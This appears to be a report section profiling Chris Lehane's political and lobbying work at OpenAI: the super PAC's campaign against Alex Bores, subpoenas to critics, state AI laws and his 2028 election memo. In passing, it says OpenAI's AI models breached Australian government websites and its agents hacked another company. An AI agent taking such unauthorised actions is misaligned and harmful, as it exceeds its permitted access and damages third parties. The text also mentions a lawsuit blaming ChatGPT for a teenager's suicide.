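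Lehane's appointment was also part of a wider change of management, in which OpenAI brought in many experienced executives. It had recently hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer from established technology companies and added seven board members. By then it had more than 1,700 employees, 80% of whom had started after ChatGPT's release, and only three of its 13 founders remained. Few of the other new executives were known, as Lehane was, for political fights.

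### How Lehane described the work

In the Semafor interview, Lehane said the central question in his job was whether "democratic AI" would prevail over "autocratic AI", by which he meant American and allied systems against Chinese ones. His model was the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where governments built an international financial system around the dollar. He pictured circles of countries, with the United States and its intelligence partners at the center, then NATO and Asian allies, then "swing states" in Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere that would have to choose between America and China. This is an unusually grand way to describe corporate lobbying, and it presents the sale of OpenAI's products to a foreign government as a gain for American foreign policy.

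His domestic proposals were more concrete. He wanted economic zones where AI companies could add energy supply faster, a national policy on transmission lines modelled on the interstate highways of the 1950s, and some computing power set aside for public use, partly as an incentive for states to take part. He also wanted Congress to find a guiding aim for AI, as he thought it had done for the internet in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which passed while he worked in the Clinton White House.

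Part of the job was defending Altman. When asked about senior staff leaving over safety, Lehane replied that the company had grown from about 700 people to almost 2,000 in a year, so the exodus had been "in and not out". But hiring more people doesn't address the complaints of those who left. He also said OpenAI had fewer than a million weekly users a year earlier. Going by the Times's figures, it had about 100 million in late 2023, so he probably misspoke.

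In the same interview he praised Altman for being the first major AI executive to call publicly for appropriate regulation. Less than five months later he told Axios that the conversation had changed, and that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". Donald Trump had returned to office, and the White House was collecting comments for a new AI strategy. Lehane had been there the week before and had held many meetings with officials.

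In a memo to the White House, OpenAI asked for preemption, meaning a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. It also asked for balanced export rules, freedom to train AI on copyrighted material, investment in infrastructure and more use of AI by the government. Lehane described an arrangement in which companies could choose to have a redesigned US AI Safety Institute test their models, and would get protection from liability under dozens of state laws if they did. This differed from Altman's 2023 proposal that companies should need the government's permission.

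Lehane wasn't solely responsible for this change. The new administration wanted different things from AI companies, and Altman remained in charge of OpenAI. Still, it was now Lehane's job to negotiate the company's position, and he seemed entirely comfortable with it. He complained that state laws treated AI like social media when it was more like electricity. But American states regulate electricity closely, so the comparison helps him less than it seems to.

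By May 2026 he was more worried about the public. In an interview at OpenAI's new Washington office, he told Axios (2026) that bad politics could crush AI companies if they didn't find ways to share the wealth they created, much as Alaska shares oil revenue with its residents. He also thought government and AI companies had become so dependent on each other that they might need a new public-private hybrid to manage the relationship.

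### His position in late 2026

Lehane now leads a much larger operation than the one he took over. According to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from just under $1.8 million in 2024, and a record $1,020,000 in the first quarter of 2026. He also represents the company abroad, including at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 and at a meeting with Trump, other heads of state and technology executives during the G7 summit that June. An OpenAI spokesperson credited him with pushing to recruit the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who had held the same post at the Commerce Department under Biden.

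The most important appointment in policy was O'Leary's. She had been chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a friend of Lehane's who decides whether to sign the state's AI bills. In *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), published on January 13, her former law firm, Jenner & Block, said she would lead global policy in a "newly created role". OpenAI had been a client of the firm. Lehane had already held the same title in 2024. The likeliest explanation is that his promotion left room for a policy chief below him, which would free him for broader political work.

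In September the global affairs team added three people to work on state policy (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, took the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, took the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan took state policy on cyber defence. The team was also losing Sanghyun Lee, who led Asia-Pacific policy, after six months, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). The reason wasn't clear, but the timing was awkward, since OpenAI was apologising that month for its AI models' breach of Australian government websites.

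Several other senior people now do work close to Lehane's, and it is less certain how they fit with his team:

- George Osborne, a former British finance minister, joined in December 2025 to run OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments on AI infrastructure. The chief operating officer announced the appointment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025).
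- Dean Ball, the architect of Trump's AI Action Plan, joined in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, as reported by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*.
- Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, became senior counselor for national security modernisation in November 2026. OpenAI said he would work with its senior leadership.

Lehane has only temporarily been responsible for communications at OpenAI. In August 2024, about a week before putting him in charge of policy, OpenAI made Hannah Wong its first chief communications officer. She reported to Altman, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024). Lehane's job was therefore narrower than his previous one at Airbnb, where he ran both policy and communications. When Wong left in January 2026, he took over her team as well and ran it for ten months.

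On November 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, would become chief corporate affairs officer and lead communications. She was to start in early December and report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, presents her as Wong's replacement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, reports that a company spokesperson described the job as new and broader, covering OpenAI's reputation, brand, social media, partnerships and efforts to build public trust.

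OpenAI had apparently never meant Lehane to keep communications, since it first offered Hazelbaker the job in the spring, before its agents hacked another company. Her appointment therefore does not seem to be a demotion for him, although it followed a year that included the hack and criticism that OpenAI said too little about its operations. He still leads global affairs. The day before her appointment, Politico published his memo on the 2028 presidential election. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the memo as a set of questions for candidates on subjects from taxes to competition with China. Lehane backed it with polling, some of which he had run himself.

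## What commentators expected and what followed

Few people made real forecasts in 2024 about what Lehane would do at OpenAI. Most of the well-known verdicts on his work there date from 2025 and 2026, when his critics already knew about the super PAC and the subpoenas, so these verdicts deserve less credit as foresight.

In his New Yorker profile of October 2024, Charles Duhigg expected Silicon Valley to "continue to bully and woo politicians" with its money and its giant user base, according to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). Lehane had told Duhigg that unions and political parties get their strength from turning out large numbers of voters, and the big internet platforms have far more users than either has members. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen published a report on crypto's election spending in August 2024. He later predicted in The New York Times that other industries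 would try to copy crypto's approach, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*.

Claypool was right about the money. Duhigg's point about users hasn't come true for OpenAI so far, since there is no sign that the company has organised ChatGPT's users into a voting bloc. This is probably because Airbnb's hosts could lose income to a cap on rentals, while most ChatGPT users wouldn't notice any loss from an AI safety law.

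### Alarm inside OpenAI and praise from outside

The former employee who wondered why OpenAI employed Lehane told Lapowsky that everyone who read the New Yorker article had much the same reaction. That reaction is understandable, because one political operative in the article described a crypto lobby ready to end the career of anyone even slightly critical of it. The operative was talking about crypto, not Lehane's plans for OpenAI, but Lehane had taken over the company's policy work only weeks earlier.

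The same person said Lehane's growing influence was part of the reason some safety-focused staff left. Departing staff's public statements only partly support this. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who resigned that October, blamed limits on what he could publish. Tom Cunningham, who left later, worried that the economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm of the company. Cunningham's concern is closer to a complaint about Lehane's side of the business, but Lapowsky doesn't report that either man named Lehane. OpenAI replied that it relies on technical input to form its policies and that the economists' work is rigorous.

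Lehane's admirers spoke to Lapowsky in early 2026. Coinbase's Emilie Choi praised him as a "guerilla warrior". Jim Steyer, who runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media, said Lehane always has a job to do but "truly cares about kids and families". A friend and former colleague said Lehane "doesn't miss" and is ruthless only once he has decided that a fight matters to him.

Lehane's admirers and critics agree that he fights hard and usually wins, but they disagree about whether OpenAI deserves his help. The admirers also have ties to him. Lehane sits on Coinbase's board, and Steyer was working with OpenAI on a ballot measure when he praised him. Steyer's brother Tom had earlier employed Lehane as a strategist. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois says Lehane works to make AI's disruption benefit people and arrives with "substantive solutions", a description too general to test except against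 particular cases.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates favourable to the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It copied Fairshake's arrangement of one affiliate for each party, and Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's former spokesman, became one of its two leaders.

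There is good evidence that Lehane was involved in the super PAC at the start. The Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in "initial conversations earlier in the year" with Brockman and the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. Lapowsky notes that The Information later reported that he "provides informal advice" to the group. The Revolving Door Project goes further, saying that setting up the super PAC was one of his first acts at OpenAI. That timing is wrong, because the group appeared a year after he took charge of policy.

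In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, OpenAI acknowledged that Brockman and his wife had supported Leading the Future, but said they had done so in a personal capacity. It said it neither directs the group's activities nor has "visibility into their operations". A person can help to start an organisation and then leave it alone, so this doesn't quite contradict the Journal's report, though the Revolving Door Project thinks it does. The claim about visibility is harder to accept, because OpenAI's president and his wife gave the group $25 million, and the company's head of global affairs had reportedly been advising it.

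Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, collects other evidence, some of it weak. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote on social media that he understood the group would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could end it. He invited corrections and got none, but that proves little. Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's sister nonprofit, Build American AI, provided more interesting evidence in June, when he referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI continued to deny being one.

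Who gives the orders may not matter much for deterring lawmakers. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon responded to similar criticism by saying that the super PAC and the global affairs team hold opposite views on some issues. That may well be true, but a congressman worried about his next primary has little reason to study the differences.

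The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which set safety requirements for companies developing the most advanced AI, but the group's ads attacked him over immigration. They accused him of helping to power deportations because he had once worked for Palantir, a software company that had a contract with the immigration enforcement agency. Bores says he left because of that contract. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, himself helped fund the super PAC. Bores thought the group had announced its opposition so early to "scare anyone else from taking action".

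Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, roughly half of what its Democratic affiliate had spent across ten House races by July 2026. He lost the June primary with 35% of the vote, just over 4,000 votes behind Micah Lasher.

The money could have decided a race that close, which was probably not true of Fairshake's campaign against Katie Porter. It came to about $2,000 per vote of the margin. But Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, who held the seat, in what CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) describes as a crowded field. There was also money on the other side. The Greek site hashmag.gr (2026), in what looks like a translation of an American report, called the race a $27 million proxy war that ended in a draw. If that total is roughly right, Leading the Future supplied less than a third of it. Some of the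 attacks may also not have hurt Bores, since being the AI industry's chief enemy may have won him votes in a Manhattan Democratic primary.

What other politicians did next is a better test of deterrence. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against tech companies or data centres in 2026, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Attacking data centres is easier than writing a safety law, and some legislators may have dropped bills without telling anyone. Still, the strategy seems to have worked less well for AI than for crypto. Few voters had an opinion on crypto in 2024, so politicians could give the industry what it wanted without losing many votes. By 2026 many voters had strong opinions about AI, and a candidate could win more votes by appealing to them than the super PAC could take away.

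### Subpoenas and other attacks on critics

Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit, opposed OpenAI's restructuring and filed a brief supporting part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder turned rival. OpenAI then served subpoenas on leaders of several nonprofits that had objected to the restructuring. A sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. In it, OpenAI demanded all documents about his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported.

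Calvin said OpenAI was trying to intimidate people who backed a bill that would bind it, and he called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life". He denied that Musk funded Encode. Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had previously funded. Lapowsky discloses that the institute has also funded the publisher of Transformer, where her article appeared.

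Calvin connected the matter to Lehane by posting a screenshot of Lehane's statement that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and writing that he had laughed out loud at it. The screenshot is evidence about the company's lobbying on the bill, but it doesn't show who ordered the subpoenas. OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, runs discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation".

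Kwon's answer is reasonable on the question of Musk's involvement. Encode had entered Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI's lawyers would want to know whether he was behind it. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a safety bill in a dispute about corporate structure. That part of the request supports Calvin's charge of intimidation, but it doesn't show that Lehane was involved. Lehane's role is inferred from his stated belief that critics should face consequences. A friend, imitating his attitude for Lapowsky, spoke as if Lehane were promising to sue every nonprofit funded by a competing billionaire, but the friend was describing his temperament rather than reporting a decision.

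Jay Edelson made a similar inference. He represents the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, in a lawsuit that blames ChatGPT for his death. OpenAI's lawyers asked for the extended family's mental health records, and for the guest lists and eulogies from the memorial service. Edelson said many of the questions were opposition research, which Lehane used to do, but he also said he had no evidence that Lehane was involved. OpenAI says Lehane has no part in its legal strategy in the case.

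Some of the ugliest attacks were linked to the super PAC. Obsolete reports that Build American AI paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future blamed a vendor acting without its knowledge and said it had ended the relationship. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also connected Build American AI to an account called "John Doomer", which posed as an opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lehane was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric as they faced personal attacks. Nobody has shown that he knew about the account. Obsolete argues that he and Brockman could probably have stopped such tactics, and it is fair to ask whether they could have, because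 they helped to start the group.

### SB 1047 and reverse federalism

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI opposed it and reportedly put an expansion of its San Francisco offices on hold while it pressed Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The company says it opposed the bill before Lehane officially took the policy job. He had been at OpenAI for months by then and could have been involved, but there is no evidence that he set the position.

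The bill also divided OpenAI's staff. Some employees signed an open letter supporting it, and Kwon told staff they could sign if they wanted to. The former employee who spoke to Lapowsky compared the policy team to a bulldog attacking bills that people supported. If OpenAI's account of the dates is right, the team was already this aggressive before Lehane took over.

His role in "reverse federalism" is much better documented, since he named the strategy and has promoted it in his own posts. The idea is to get large states to pass matching AI laws that then serve as a national standard. It became more important to OpenAI in late 2025, when the Trump administration was struggling to get preemption through Congress.

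California had by then enacted SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote Bores's RAISE Act to resemble SB 53 before signing it in December 2025. Lehane praised her for harmonising the two laws and wrote that regulating AI was "a game of chess, not checkers". In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill with similar language. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI's input helped water down the California and New York bills. It cites more than $300,000 in reported lobbying in California over the 2025–2026 legislative cycle and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025. Those figures show that OpenAI lobbied, but not how much it influenced the bills compared with others who wanted changes.

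The strategy appears to conflict with that of Leading the Future, which wants federal law to override the states. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that the positions stop contradicting each other once OpenAI's request for national rules is added. In her view, the constant is "who holds the pen". Her argument has considerable merit, because a company that helps to write the first three state laws has also written much of the likely federal one. OpenAI has been open about the connection. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which it published in June, proposes a federal framework based on the emerging consensus in state safety laws.

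But "resistance to regulation" no longer describes all of Lehane's work. In March 2025 he offered voluntary testing in exchange for protection from liability under state laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on September 9, he asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what AI systems can do, and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. Stan reports that OpenAI also asked California to toughen a law it had once fought. By November, in an interview in VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he was promising new proposals for "speed limits" on the most powerful systems.

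Lehane says the change is a response to rapidly advancing AI capabilities. It also came in a year when OpenAI's agents had hacked another company and Democrats looked likely to win the House. Whatever the motive, a binding rule is a real concession only if it would stop OpenAI from doing something it wants to do.

### The child-safety measure

OpenAI's ballot measure on child safety is the only disputed tactic that the company attributes to Lehane. In the autumn of 2025, Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on AI and children. OpenAI introduced a competing, less extensive one a few months later. Critics said the company hoped an expensive and confusing fight would defeat both, and Common Sense called OpenAI's measure a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". The two sides then agreed on a joint proposal with age checks and other safeguards. Bourgeois told Lapowsky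 that Lehane had led the decision to introduce the rival measure, out of urgency about protecting children, and that the joint version was "exactly what we set out to achieve".

Perhaps it was, but a rival measure is also a good way to force a negotiation, because the other side must either compromise or pay for a campaign against a much richer opponent. Steyer got a partner with money and an agreement he was willing to defend, although other child-safety groups objected to it. Asked whether he stood by his organisation's earlier criticism, he answered, "We said what we said. Period." The episode fits Lehane's record at Airbnb, where he often combined pressure with a deal, and it complicates the picture of him as someone who simply crushes opponents.

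### Sharing the wealth and "2028: The AI Election"

Lehane spent much of 2026 arguing that the public should get more out of AI. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reported that in January he urged candidates to support free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker of productivity gains from technology, and public-benefit corporate structures, a form OpenAI had itself adopted. In May he compared sharing AI wealth to Alaska's oil payments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company also invited outside ideas on the subject and received more than 400 responses. Nobody predicted this side of his work in 2024. So far, these are proposals for governments to consider, and most would require little of OpenAI until they become law.

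His fullest statement is "2028: The AI Election", a memo that Politico published just before the midterms. OpenAI's newsletter ran it as an essay on November 4 under the title *Special Edition* (2026). He compares 2028 to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered a new social contract to people who felt powerless. He argues that candidates need a "third path" that rejects both AI development without speed limits and control of the technology by "a self-appointed elite". He asks them five questions, about safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and the race with China.

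He supports the argument with his own polling, in which 66% of voters want AI development to continue and 24% favour a pause. But the 66% includes the 53% of voters who want stronger safeguards and oversight. In total, 77% want either stronger safeguards or a pause, and only 13% want development to continue without stronger safeguards. The polling supports regulation at least as well as it supports his case against a pause.

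The most disputed passage is about data centres. Stanciuc describes Lehane's scenario, in which Democratic candidates raise their hands at an early event to support a moratorium, and six months later the United States loses its lead to China for lack of computing power. He wrote that this could be "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", a popular position that later damaged the politicians who took it. A candidate's support for a moratorium wouldn't stop any construction within six months, so the warning only makes sense if it is about future embarrassment.

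On November 3, voters decided against data centres in all but one of 41 ballot measures, by Merchant's count. He called data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" three of the election's biggest losers. Lehane could reply that the Iraq vote also looked politically safe in 2002, and nobody can check his prediction until 2028.

His explanation of the opposition is less persuasive. He told VandeHei and Allen that the local debates were "democracy in action" and that communities should hold companies accountable. In the essay, he also reported that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. The two claims are compatible, but the second has the same weakness as his 1995 memo on the Clinton scandals, because finding out who spreads a complaint doesn't show whether it is false.

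In response, OpenAI promised local benefits, proposed state laws giving residents a say in projects, and began calling data centres "AI compute campuses". In *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026), the brand strategist Allen Adamson said that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse." A site for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline, Michigan, already had a friendlier name, "The Barn", when residents were protesting against it in July.
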